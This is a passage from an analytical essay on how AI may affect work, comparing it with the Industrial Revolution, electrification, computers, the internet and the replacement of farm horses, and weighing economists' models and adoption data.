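How well workers did also depends on what would have happened without machines. The British population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could have sustained without falling wages. Crafts calculates that in earlier times such growth would have reduced real wages by about a quarter, whereas they actually rose by 12 percent. By that comparison, workers did well. But industrial growth may have encouraged some of the population growth, in which case wages in a Britain without machines would have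 done better than this prediction.

Steam engines can't explain any of these versions of the pause. Crafts estimates that they added only 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, when wages were rising.

The harm to handloom weavers is much clearer than the harm to the average worker. Spinning machines at first made yarn plentiful, which increased demand for weavers. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then power looms took over their work. By 1830 they earned 75 pence again, and by 1850 only 43,000 remained. Their pay in 1830 looks unchanged if the comparison starts in 1770, but 73 percent lower if it starts in 1805. The British case is therefore weak evidence that machines reduce labour's share of income, but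 strong evidence that they can ruin an occupation while the average worker gets slowly better off.

### Displacement and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain such histories with two opposing effects. In the *displacement effect*, machines take over tasks that people used to do. In the *reinstatement effect*, firms create new tasks that people do better than machines. The balance between the two determines how much of the economy's work people do.

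In a simple version of their model, buyers spend the same amount on every task, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over six of them. Labour's share drops from 60 to 54 percent. Total wages then fall by a tenth if output stays the same, and output must rise by about 11 percent to keep them level. If six new tasks for people then replace six of the tasks that machines do, labour's share returns to 60 percent.

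A machine that is far cheaper than the worker it replaces may raise output enough to protect total wages without any new tasks. Dial telephones didn't raise output that much, so the new tasks for secretaries mattered a great deal. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation encourages employers to create new tasks, because displaced workers are easy to hire. In their model, the new tasks may not arrive in time for the people who lost the old ones, and may not suit their skills.

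### How much work is new?

The best-known evidence for the reinstatement effect comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. They compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's list of job titles and estimated that about 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in titles that did not exist in 1940.

That number depends heavily on the base year. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the same data to calculate how much employment was in job titles from more recent periods.

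| Base year | Share of 2018 employment in titles added since |
|---|---|
| 1940 | About 60% |
| 1990 | 20% |
| 2000 | 10% |

Starting in 1940 gives new job titles 78 years to accumulate. The 10 percent figure covers 18 years, so it is a better starting point for estimating how much new work AI might create over the next two decades.

The figures also depend on when and how officials revised the lists. Titles added during the 1930s accounted for 10 percent of employment in 1940, and titles added during the 1940s for 27 percent in 1950. The Census Bureau reorganised its index for 1950, so part of that jump probably comes from relabelling existing jobs. The 60 percent figure spans the same revision, so it may also be too high.

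Different lists of job titles can even reverse the trend. In Autor and colleagues' data, titles added during the previous decade tripled from 3.8 percent of employment in 1990 to 11.4 percent in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin, who compared different editions, found that new work fell by nearly half, from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000. Depending on the list, someone could use the 1990s to argue that computers either sped up or slowed the creation of new work.

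A new job title is also an imperfect sign of a new task. Feigenbaum and Gross mention "medical stenographer", a title that emerged in the period they studied. Taking notes was old work, but employing someone to take them for a doctor was new. Work can also change without a new title, as when a lawyer remains a lawyer while AI changes most of the job. Title counts can therefore overstate or understate how much work has changed.

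The 60 percent figure also doesn't measure how many jobs machines destroyed. Esposito and Zhang compare new work with job losses between 1990 and 2018. They count the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time workers in new job titles and 11.1 million lost from occupations that shrank, or almost three new jobs for each one lost. If occupations that grew more slowly than total employment also count as losing jobs, the losses rise to 29.6 million and the ratio falls to 1.09. Neither version isolates the jobs lost to automation, since occupations shrink for many other reasons.

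### Why losses appear before new jobs

Even if new work eventually replaces what AI takes, statistics may show the losses years before the gains. Esposito and Zhang, both affiliated with micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI, explain why by comparing two uses of the same AI system. A software company that already has customers and a support desk can use it to cut staff hours quickly. An entrepreneur can use it to build a new product, but still has to make the product reliable, find customers and raise money. The founder may work alone for years without appearing in payroll statistics, which count only employees.

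They find a similar sequence in the computer era. Between 1978 and 1998, employment at American firms that existed before 1978 fell by 5.7 million. Firms that hired their first employees in 1978 or later had 45.7 million workers by 1998, or 42 percent of the national payroll. Anyone who followed only the established firms would have seen employment fall while the economy grew.

The 42 percent has the same base-year problem as the 60 percent. A firm that opened in 1980 still counts as new in 1998, so the share would have grown over those 20 years even without computers. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that this accounting doesn't identify an effect of technology.

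The comparison of 84 industries is a better test. By 1982, in industries one standard deviation more exposed to automation than average, employment at older firms had fallen behind by about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 workforce. Newer firms had made up less than 1 percentage point of that. By 1998 the shortfall at older firms was about 9 points, and newer firms had made up about 6. The early loss is fairly well established, but the later recovery is uncertain because the 6-point estimate has a standard error of 7, which makes the data compatible with both no replacement and full replacement.

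For AI, Esposito and Zhang examined 72 industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. Existing workplaces in industries more exposed to language models lost jobs equal to 14.7 percent of 2019 employment, compared with 12.5 percent in less exposed industries. That difference is well within the margin of error. Openings of new workplaces don't vary clearly with exposure either.

In their simulations, if AI became 50 percent more efficient overnight, paid hours would fall by 4.6 percent at once and recover in about three years. Payroll data rule that out. If the same improvement were spread over seven years, which they think is closer to AI's actual pace, hours would fall by at most 0.23 percent and recover after nearly seven years. Payroll data are too noisy to reveal such a small dip, so the data fit both a slow effect and no effect.

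Delays in recording new work make it even harder to choose an end date. When Esposito and Zhang assume that hours in new activities enter the statistics one to three years late on average, the 0.23 percent dip looks like a fall of 0.6 to 1 percent, and the recovery seems to take about 8 to 12 years. Anyone who stopped counting in year seven would report losses that new work had already offset.

There are early signs of new activity outside the payroll data. Studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find that business formation has risen by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI is most useful to founders. The number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, more than the net gain of 0.89 million private payroll jobs. However, most of these businesses are part-time, and nobody has shown that AI caused the increase. If AI lets a founder run a company alone, new firms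 may create fewer jobs than new firms did in the 1980s.

### If AI can do the new tasks too

The recovery in Esposito and Zhang's simulations relies on work that AI leaves to people. In their model, the paid hours needed to make one unit of output are

ℓ = 1 − (1 − v)a

where *a* is the share of tasks that AI does and *v* is the time a person spends checking and correcting AI's work on a task that would otherwise take an hour. If AI does half the tasks and checking takes a tenth of the original time, ℓ is 0.55. If AI does every task, only the checking remains and ℓ is 0.1. If AI can also check its own work, ℓ is zero.

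In the model, people still develop and maintain new products. An AI that could substitute for people across cognitive work could do most of that too. In the telephone case, it could have taken the new secretarial work as well as the operators' jobs, though it could not have waited tables without capable robots.

How long people keep doing a new task matters as much as how often new tasks appear. Suppose that each year new tasks replace 1 percent of the economy's work, and that people do each new task for 60 years before machines take it over. In the long run, people would do 60 percent of all work. If machines took over each new task after five years instead, people would do only 5 percent. The evidence from job titles is about how often new work appears. AI might leave that rate unchanged, or even raise it, and still leave people with little to do if it takes over new tasks quickly.

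Restrepo has applied this reasoning to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he takes to mean that computers can do all economically valuable work, including physical work. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), he separates work that growth can't continue without from work that is useful but not essential to growth. As computing power expands, firms automate all the essential work, and people may keep some of the rest. Employers will not pay a person more than a computer would cost for the same job, so

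highest wage = computing power needed to do the work × price of computing power

Output then grows with the supply of computing power, while the number of workers doesn't, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Wages need not approach zero, because a tiny share of an enormous output can still be a good income. But wages stop rising along with output, unlike in Britain after 1840, when the two rose together.

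Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) gets both hopeful and bleak results from one model. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually master more complex ones. If people can do tasks of unlimited complexity, and enough of the economy's work is very complex, people never run out of valuable work and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

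Wages can also fall before machines reach that limit. Automation pushes people into the remaining tasks, while investment in machines and buildings raises demand for workers in those tasks. If automation moves faster than investment, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks and wages fall. Allen's account of Britain resembles a temporary version of this problem that ended when capital caught up. But British investors in 1840 still needed people to run their machines, so the recovery is weak evidence about an economy where investors don't need workers.

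Optimists often reply with the principle of *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people can keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything, as long as computing power is scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either $500 of drug research or $50 of bookkeeping, and a person could do the same bookkeeping in an hour. Using the computer for bookkeeping would sacrifice $500 of research, so its owner gains by paying a person up to $50 to do the bookkeeping.

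This argument is sound, but it depends on the supply of computing power. If companies can keep adding capacity at $5 an hour, they will do so until the most valuable research is done and an extra hour of computing is worth only about $5. A computer can then do the bookkeeping for $5, and a person can't charge more. Comparative advantage means people can still be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that their pay will cover rent and food. Smith and Restrepo use the same calculation but differ on how expensive computing will remain.

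Another reason for optimism is that people may keep paying for human teachers, nurses, musicians or priests even when a machine could provide a similar service. That would violate Restrepo's assumption that computers can do all valuable work, because customers would be paying partly for the presence of a person. In Korinek and Suh's model, these services would be tasks that machines could never master.

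The crucial question is therefore whether buyers will spend enough on work that only people can do, or that they will accept only from people. Suppose wages are 60 percent of income today and AI makes the economy ten times larger. If people spend 10 percent of that larger income on such work, total wages rise by two-thirds. If they spend 3 percent, total wages fall by half. Past labour-saving machines provide little evidence about which is more likely, because buyers in the Industrial Revolution and the telephone age could rarely get the whole service from a machine.

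## Comparing AI with electricity, computers and the internet

People who agree about how much work AI will eventually do can still disagree about how soon. They usually forecast the speed by comparing AI with electricity, computers and the internet, general-purpose technologies that took years or decades to change how most people worked. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this reference class in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades, which would give people and institutions time to adapt.

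### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electrical generator). David wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, and he found a precedent in American factories.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the shaft kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. Many early buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, factory owners found that electrification alone did not make their factories much more efficient.

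The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then put machines where the work required and lay out the whole building as a production line. The new arrangements gave workers more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment. Owners had little reason to tear down a steam-powered factory that still ran well, and many waited until they needed a new building.

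According to Devine (1983), steam engines still provided about 80 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery around 1900. By 1920 electricity had overtaken steam, and by 1929 electric motors provided about 78 percent. The length of this transition depends on which year is counted as its start.

| Year zero | Years until electricity overtook steam (1920) |
|---|---|
| 1866, Werner von Siemens invents the dynamo | 54 |
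| 1882, Thomas Edison opens his first central power station | 38 |
| 1884, a factory first uses an electric motor | 36 |
| 1896, a power line connects Niagara Falls to Buffalo | 24 |

All four dates are defensible. In David's account, as Narayanan and Kapoor retell it, productivity gains arrived nearly 40 years after Edison's station. *Computers, Growth, and Google* quotes the writer Olaf Gersemann, who begins with Siemens. Esposito and Zhang begin with Niagara because they want the first product that customers could use on a large scale. Two people may therefore be describing the same factories even if one says electricity took half a century and the other says a quarter of a century.

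### Computers and the productivity statistics

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth in the usual measure, labour productivity (output per hour worked), had slowed in the early 1970s, just as computers were spreading. Economists spent years trying to explain this "Solow paradox".

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews the common explanations for the paradox. One is that computers, though visible in offices, were a small part of the economy's equipment. The full version of the paper, which Brookings (2016) put online, adds that people were collecting anecdotes from newspapers and their own companies that didn't match the national totals. Other economists doubted the totals. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that statisticians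 have long struggled to measure output in services, where many of the computers were.

The paradox looked quite different ten years later, and different again ten years after that.

| Years | Productivity growth per year | Conclusion it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.4% | The economy once grew faster without computers on every desk |
| 1979–1997 | 1.2% | Computers have not raised productivity |
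| 1987–1995 | 1.6% | The gains are still missing |
| 1995–2005 | 3.0% | Computers have created a "new economy" |
| 2005–2007 | 1.4% | The boom is fading |
| 2007–2019 | 1.4% | The gains were temporary |

The first two figures come from Issues in Science and Technology. The next three are derived from the official index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, and the last is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*. The series differ slightly, so small gaps between rows mean little, but the doubling after 1995 and the halving after 2005 are too large to result from those differences.

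Economic opinion changed with the growth figures. In the 1990s *The New York Review of Books* described enthusiasts who had "seen the new economy" and pointed out that the share of businesses investing in computers had risen from about 40 percent in 1977 to more than 80 percent. By the 2010s, economists were again looking for reasons why growth was slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) lists several, including weaker innovation, the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and faulty measurement.

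David argued in 1990 that the gains from computers might be late, and growth accelerated five years afterwards. Few historical analogies have passed a test of that kind. But the boom lasted only ten years, which his argument gave no reason to expect. AI may also fail to raise growth permanently, even once firms have reorganised.

The table also breaks one of the rules for choosing dates, because 1995 and 2005 are turning points in the outcome itself. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, divides the same period by business cycle instead. Growth was 1.7 percent a year in the cycle that began in 1981, 2.4 percent in the cycles that began in 1990 and 2001, and 1.5 percent in the one that began in 2007. The computer boom is still visible, but the acceleration is about half as large as in the table. These rates also suggest that the 1.2 percent figure for the years before 1997 was too low.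 Later revisions, or differences in what the series cover, seem to have removed part of the paradox economists were trying to explain.

The boom disappears when growth is averaged over a longer period. Between 1987 and 2007 productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year, the same as the Bureau of Labor Statistics average for 1947 to 2007. This doesn't mean computers made no difference, because without them growth might have stayed at the 1.6 percent of the late 1980s and early 1990s, or fallen further.

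In *Computer and Dynamo*, the longer version of his paper, David stresses the need to judge the effects of information technology over a long enough period. This is good advice for anyone tempted to dismiss a young technology, but it also makes the analogy hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the gains will take a few more years.

### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give a more exact version of David's argument. When firms adopt a general-purpose technology, they spend heavily on redesigning work, training people and building software. National statistics include the hours spent on this work but miss much of what it produces. Measured productivity therefore dips or stalls at first and rises later, in a J shape. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* applies the idea to AI, noting that an important innovation can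 seem to hurt productivity while businesses are still learning to use it.

Suppose 100 people make 100 units a year. Their employer assigns ten of them to reorganise the work, and output falls to 90. The next year all 100 return to production with better methods and make 120. The real gain is 20 percent, but a study that starts in the year of the reorganisation will report a gain of 33 percent, and one that ends in that year will report a loss of 10 percent.

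Low productivity growth today could therefore come before a boom, or it could mean that AI is less useful than its buyers hoped. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to measure spending on reorganisation directly and check whether the firms that spent most later outperformed the others. High productivity growth may also have causes other than AI. The Congressional Research Service found that productivity had grown faster since 2020 than in the previous business cycle, but thought that too few people were using AI at work for it to be the reason.

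### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

A technology's effects show up late in productivity, so many people look at adoption instead. Esposito and Zhang, whose payroll data don't yet show an effect of AI, have placed four technologies on a common timeline. They distinguish the breakthrough, the first usable product and the arrival of a mass standard. For computers, these are the microprocessor in 1971, the first mass-market personal computers (PCs) in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they are AlexNet, an image-recognition system, in 2012, the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 and ChatGPT in November 2022. For the internet, they use one date, its commercial opening in 1995.

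Their main comparison counts from each technology's first usable product. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. In 1984, seven years after the first mass-market PCs, 25 percent of workers used a computer at work, and the share reached 46 percent only in 1993. In 2001, six years after the internet opened to commercial use, 42 percent used it at work, and the share was the same in 2003. By this measure, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than the PC.

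ChatGPT, however, was less than four years old when AI reached 45 percent. The table below shows how long each technology took to reach 42 percent of workers, the highest level in the internet figures. Straight lines between the survey dates put AI at that level around the end of 2025 and computers in 1991. The first row adds older starting points: the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field, the ENIAC computer of 1946, and the first links of ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, in 1969.

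| Year zero | AI | Computers | Internet | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the field (1956, 1946, 1969) | 69 years | 45 years | 32 years | Internet |
| Breakthrough (2012, 1971) | 13 years | 20 years | n/a | AI |
| First usable product (2019, 1977, 1995) | 7 years | 14 years | 6 years | Internet, narrowly |
| Mass standard (2022, 1981, 1995) | 3 years | 10 years | 6 years | AI |

AI is the slowest of the three technologies when measured from the origin of each field and the fastest when measured from a mass standard. The internet's narrow lead is effectively a tie, because its figure jumped from 26 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2001, which may be partly due to how the survey question was asked.

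As with cash machines, the right year zero depends on the question. A forecast of how fast offices will change should start when an ordinary worker could first have used the technology, which makes GPT-2 a doubtful choice. It could continue a passage of text, but hardly anyone outside research had a use for it, whereas shops were selling PCs to the public in 1977. Starting from ChatGPT is too late, because people were already using other products, such as coding assistants, in the years before it.

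AI has spread quickly partly because the technologies it runs on were already widespread, and this advantage remains whichever date is chosen. In 1981 an employer had to buy a PC for each worker, whereas in 2022 most office workers already had a computer and an internet connection and could try ChatGPT free of charge.

### What counts as use

The choice of measure can change the ranking as much as the choice of end date. The 45 percent includes everyone who uses AI for work, however rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. About a third of workers were using it for their jobs then. If they worked average hours, they used it for an average of between 35 minutes and four hours of a 40-hour week. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity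 by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that an assisted hour was about 25 percent more productive than an ordinary one.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer that, after accounting for hours of use and the price of a PC, AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC did. They may be right, but they give no comparable figure for hours of PC use in the early 1980s, so the comparison is incomplete. Hours of use are also becoming a poorer measure of adoption, because a worker can spend five minutes instructing an AI agent that then works alone for the rest of the day.

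Counting firms makes AI adoption look slower than counting workers does. Esposito and Zhang report Census Bureau figures showing that 3.7 percent of American businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent did by October 2025. The bureau then broadened its question to cover AI in any part of the business, and the figure was 17 percent in November and 24 percent in October 2026. Joining the two series would make it seem that adoption rose more than sixfold in three years, but a large part of that rise came from the new wording.

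Employees can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, so firms often lag behind their workers in adopting AI, and a firm may report no AI use while half its staff rely on it. The share of workers using AI is therefore a better guide to how many people have tried it, and the share of firms is probably a better guide to how many organisations have begun to adapt to it. Electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power eight years after Niagara, and David's argument implies that even that tenth did little for productivity until owners rebuilt their factories.

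### The "normal technology" debate

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Different things limit the speed of each step, so faster progress in the laboratory may not speed up the later ones.

Their examples come mostly from work where mistakes can cause serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because it used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop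 because engineers couldn't let them learn from unlimited crashes.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarify their argument by restating it as a claim about what causes AI's effects. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society can shape its effects at that stage. They compare AI with electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean minor, and they don't expect AI's abilities to stop improving. They propose treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. But their proposal is still a choice of reference class, because their expectation of slow change comes largely from those other technologies.

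The clarification also says that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but many of them won't use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. This is weaker evidence for slow change than it seems, because a change to the product later removed a barrier that had looked like human habit. When OpenAI released GPT-5, the software began choosing the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically.

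Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about ChatGPT's growth has a similar weakness. They object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, because it took about another year to reach 200 million. The chart does end at a point that makes growth look especially fast. But their own end date made growth appear to level off, and more than a billion people now use AI.

The blogger and doctor Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster change. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine the pace of change. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors were already asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for approval. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used it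 for clinical decisions. He expects the most important users to be AI companies, along with governments and armed forces.

The two sides disagree even about doctors' use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The surveys presumably asked different questions of different doctors. Neither number measures how much medical work has changed, because a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT still sees the patient and signs the prescription.

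Alexander's point about AI companies is stronger. These companies face few regulations, know the technology well and can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of models could help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Factory electrification is a poor guide to this process because electric motors did not help design better motors. In 2025 Alexander's group expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems capable enough to remove many of the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

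Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their clarification that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as clinical trials or the time it takes to reform an institution. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. They and Alexander disagree mainly about whether a sufficiently capable system could do the reorganising that people did in the age of electricity. Alexander assumes it could, while Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the main limits are laws, habits and conflicts of interest, which intelligence doesn't remove.

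By November 2026 the argument had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will set the pace, but they now treat obstacles as something to study and remove. For instance, if AI speeds up drug discovery and clinical trials become the bottleneck, they want to know how to make trials faster and more efficient. They are also founding a research organisation that will test for signs of recursive self-improvement. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones.

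In this version, people can change how long the delay lasts, which makes the theory easier to defend but its forecast less definite. If governments and firms remove bottlenecks quickly, AI's effects could arrive much sooner than electricity's did, and the theory would still be right.

Other critics accept that adoption may be slow but deny that this makes AI normal. A hospital's ten-year delay reflects how hospitals work, and it would be the same whether the hospital was adopting a better filing system or a machine that could replace its staff. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* makes the related point that human-like machine minds would raise questions about consciousness and legal rights that no earlier technology raised, however fast such machines spread.

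The timing forecast is about institutions, so this objection doesn't refute it. But the objection shows that we can't determine from the forecast what AI will be able to do, or what work will remain for people once institutions have adapted.

### How well these technologies fit AI

The five tests for a reference class give mixed results. Electricity, computers and the internet mostly did parts of jobs and left people to run the machines, so they are a reasonable match for much of today's office AI but a poor match for a system that can do most mental work from start to finish.

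The comparison is weakest on the question about new tasks. Factory owners waited decades for the gains from electricity partly because people had to invent the new layouts without any help from the motors. AI can already draft a new workflow or write the software for it. It may be less able to do other parts of the job, such as learning what a firm's employees know but have never written down, or getting two departments to agree.

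Cost and supply also suggest that AI will spread faster, since AI companies' customers don't have to wire a building. The productivity record suggests that earlier change happened over decades, and a faster transition would leave workers less time to move to other jobs. The record doesn't show whether displaced workers find such jobs.

Finally, authors choose these technologies because they succeeded, and leave out inventions that people expected to transform the economy but that didn't. The class can therefore be used to estimate how long a transformation by AI might take if it happens, but not how likely it is to happen. The class is also very small, and its members overlap, since the internet runs on computers and computers run on electricity.

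Past technologies suggest a wide range of dates for AI's effects. Productivity growth accelerated 18 years after the first mass-market PCs, and 18 years after GPT-2 is 2037. Electricity overtook steam 24 years after Niagara, which corresponds to 2043. But measured from the same starting points, workers took up AI about twice as fast as computers. If the wait for productivity gains were also half as long, the gains would appear in 2028. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether reorganisation speeds up along with adoption, and three past technologies are not enough to settle the question. New firms may provide the best early evidence, because they can organise themselves around AI without dismantling anything first.

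Supporters of this reference class need a separate argument about what happens once AI has spread. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, yet the effect on productivity was small and only some professions collapsed. He expects most knowledge work to pass through AI in a similar way, with people increasingly specifying tasks and supervising the systems that do them. He and Kapoor think that businesses will keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI would make too many costly mistakes. That is a claim about how reliable AI will become, and it can't be tested against the history of the internet. AI that no longer needed supervision could spread as slowly as the electric motor did and still eventually leave far fewer jobs.

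## Comparing AI with substitutes that can do the whole job

Horses are the best-known case of workers that machines replaced almost completely. American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840, 25.2 million in 1920 and 3.1 million in 1960. If AI comes to do most mental work without supervision, office workers may have more in common with those horses than with bank tellers. Chess players are another comparison, because computers went from losing to them easily to beating them easily in about twenty years. Immigration and foreign trade are a third, because they have sometimes exposed workers to sudden competition from people who could do their whole job.

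### Counting the horses

The table uses the 1959 Census of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*, except for the 1960 count, which is in Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007).

| Window | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–1900 | 4.3 to 21.5 | +397% |
| 1900–1920 | 21.5 to 25.2 | +17% |
| 1920–1930 | 25.2 to 18.9 | −25% |
| 1930–1950 | 18.9 to 7.6 | −60% |
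| 1920–1960 | 25.2 to 3.1 | −88% |
| 1840–1960 | 4.3 to 3.1 | −29% |

An observer in 1900 had good reason to think that machines were good for horses. The number of horses had grown at every census since 1840, and slightly faster overall than the human population, even as railways spread. Railways destroyed some of the horses' work. In England, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station, and this short-distance work more than made up for the lost coach routes. *The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, a business-history paper, adds that technical progress made horses cheaper to feed and house. Extending the growth of the 1890s would have predicted 49 million farm horses and mules for 1940, but the census counted 13.9 million.

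Csorba (1959) wrote in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, for the US Department of Agriculture, that machines had almost completely replaced the animals and that most of the decline was over. The fall in their numbers understated how much work the animals had lost, since about two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules in 1956 worked them on fewer than ten days that year.

With a later end date, the horse population appears to have recovered. A survey for the American Horse Council, a lobbying group, estimated that there were 9.2 million horses in 2003, more than twice the farm count of 1840. Most were for recreation, so the increase doesn't mean that horses returned to farm work or haulage. The Department of Agriculture found 3.75 million in 2002, but it counts only animals on farms that produce goods for sale.

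Counting horses and mules together can change the date of the peak. In USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), the number of horses on and off farms falls from 23.0 million in 1910 to 21.5 million in 1920. The combined farm total in the table above still rises over that decade because farmers acquired 1.2 million more mules. The decline in horses alone therefore starts before 1920, while the combined farm total peaks in 1918.

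The number of horses and mules fell much faster off farms than on them. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites estimates that the off-farm population dropped from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, a fall of 89 percent, while the number on farms fell by only 8 percent. The often-quoted 1920 peak of 27.3 million hides this difference because it combines the two groups. It includes about 2.1 million off-farm animals, whereas the 1840 and 1960 figures people compare it with cover only farms. Including those animals in the peak barely changes the fall by 1960, which is 89 percent with them and 88 percent without.

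Farms changed more slowly because the early tractor could do only some of a horse's work. It was huge, and it could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. In a 1915 sales booklet, a tractor maker still told farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The first tractor that could work among row crops appeared in 1924, and rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors better at hauling. By 1940 tractors supplied about 65 percent of the pulling power on American farms, yet 72 percent of farms still had a horse or a mule.

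Falling prices for horses and mules gave people reason to worry years before the animals became scarce. In January 1925, when farms had only about 12 percent fewer of them than in 1920, USDA was already blaming motor vehicles for the decline in their market value. The farm slump of the early 1920s may also have lowered prices.

### From Leontief to Jones

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses to argue that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production. American unemployment had passed 10 percent the year before, but it soon fell and has generally stayed far below that since, so his forecast looks wrong after four decades. A defender can reply that horses also did well for decades before their decline. This makes the analogy as hard to refute as the claim that productivity gains from computers were merely late.

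In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee revived Leontief's comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* to challenge a standard reply to fears about automation. The reply is that people's wants have no limit, so it is a mistake to assume a fixed amount of work, which economists call the "lump of labor fallacy." Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that someone in the early 1900s could have said the same about work for horses. People did go on to want far more transport, but engines provided it. Unlimited wants therefore guarantee human work only if people are needed to meet them.

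Brynjolfsson and McAfee nevertheless thought it unlikely that machines would replace human labour within a decade. They were right about the decade, but some of their reasons have held up less well, such as their claims that people had vastly better common sense than computers and were better at coming up with useful ideas in most fields. Their examples of physical skill, such as clearing a restaurant table, have held up better than their examples of mental skill.

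Jones gave the argument its current form in a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025, which he published that December. He says that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but the number on farms fell by 60 percent in that period. The largest twenty-year fall in the five-yearly figures was 78 percent, from 1940 to 1960. He hopes that people will get "the two decades that horses did", but the decline from the peak took about four decades for farm horses and fewer than two for city horses. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether employers who adopt AI will behave more like cab companies or like small farmers.

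His account of his own work is more informative than his dates. In 2024 he and other experienced staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Within six months of the company's model becoming good enough to help, 80 percent of those questions no longer reached them, and the model was answering 30,000 a month. People were giving under 3 percent of the answers. The total number of questions had grown almost eightfold, but at that share, keeping the staff as busy as before would have required nearly fortyfold growth.

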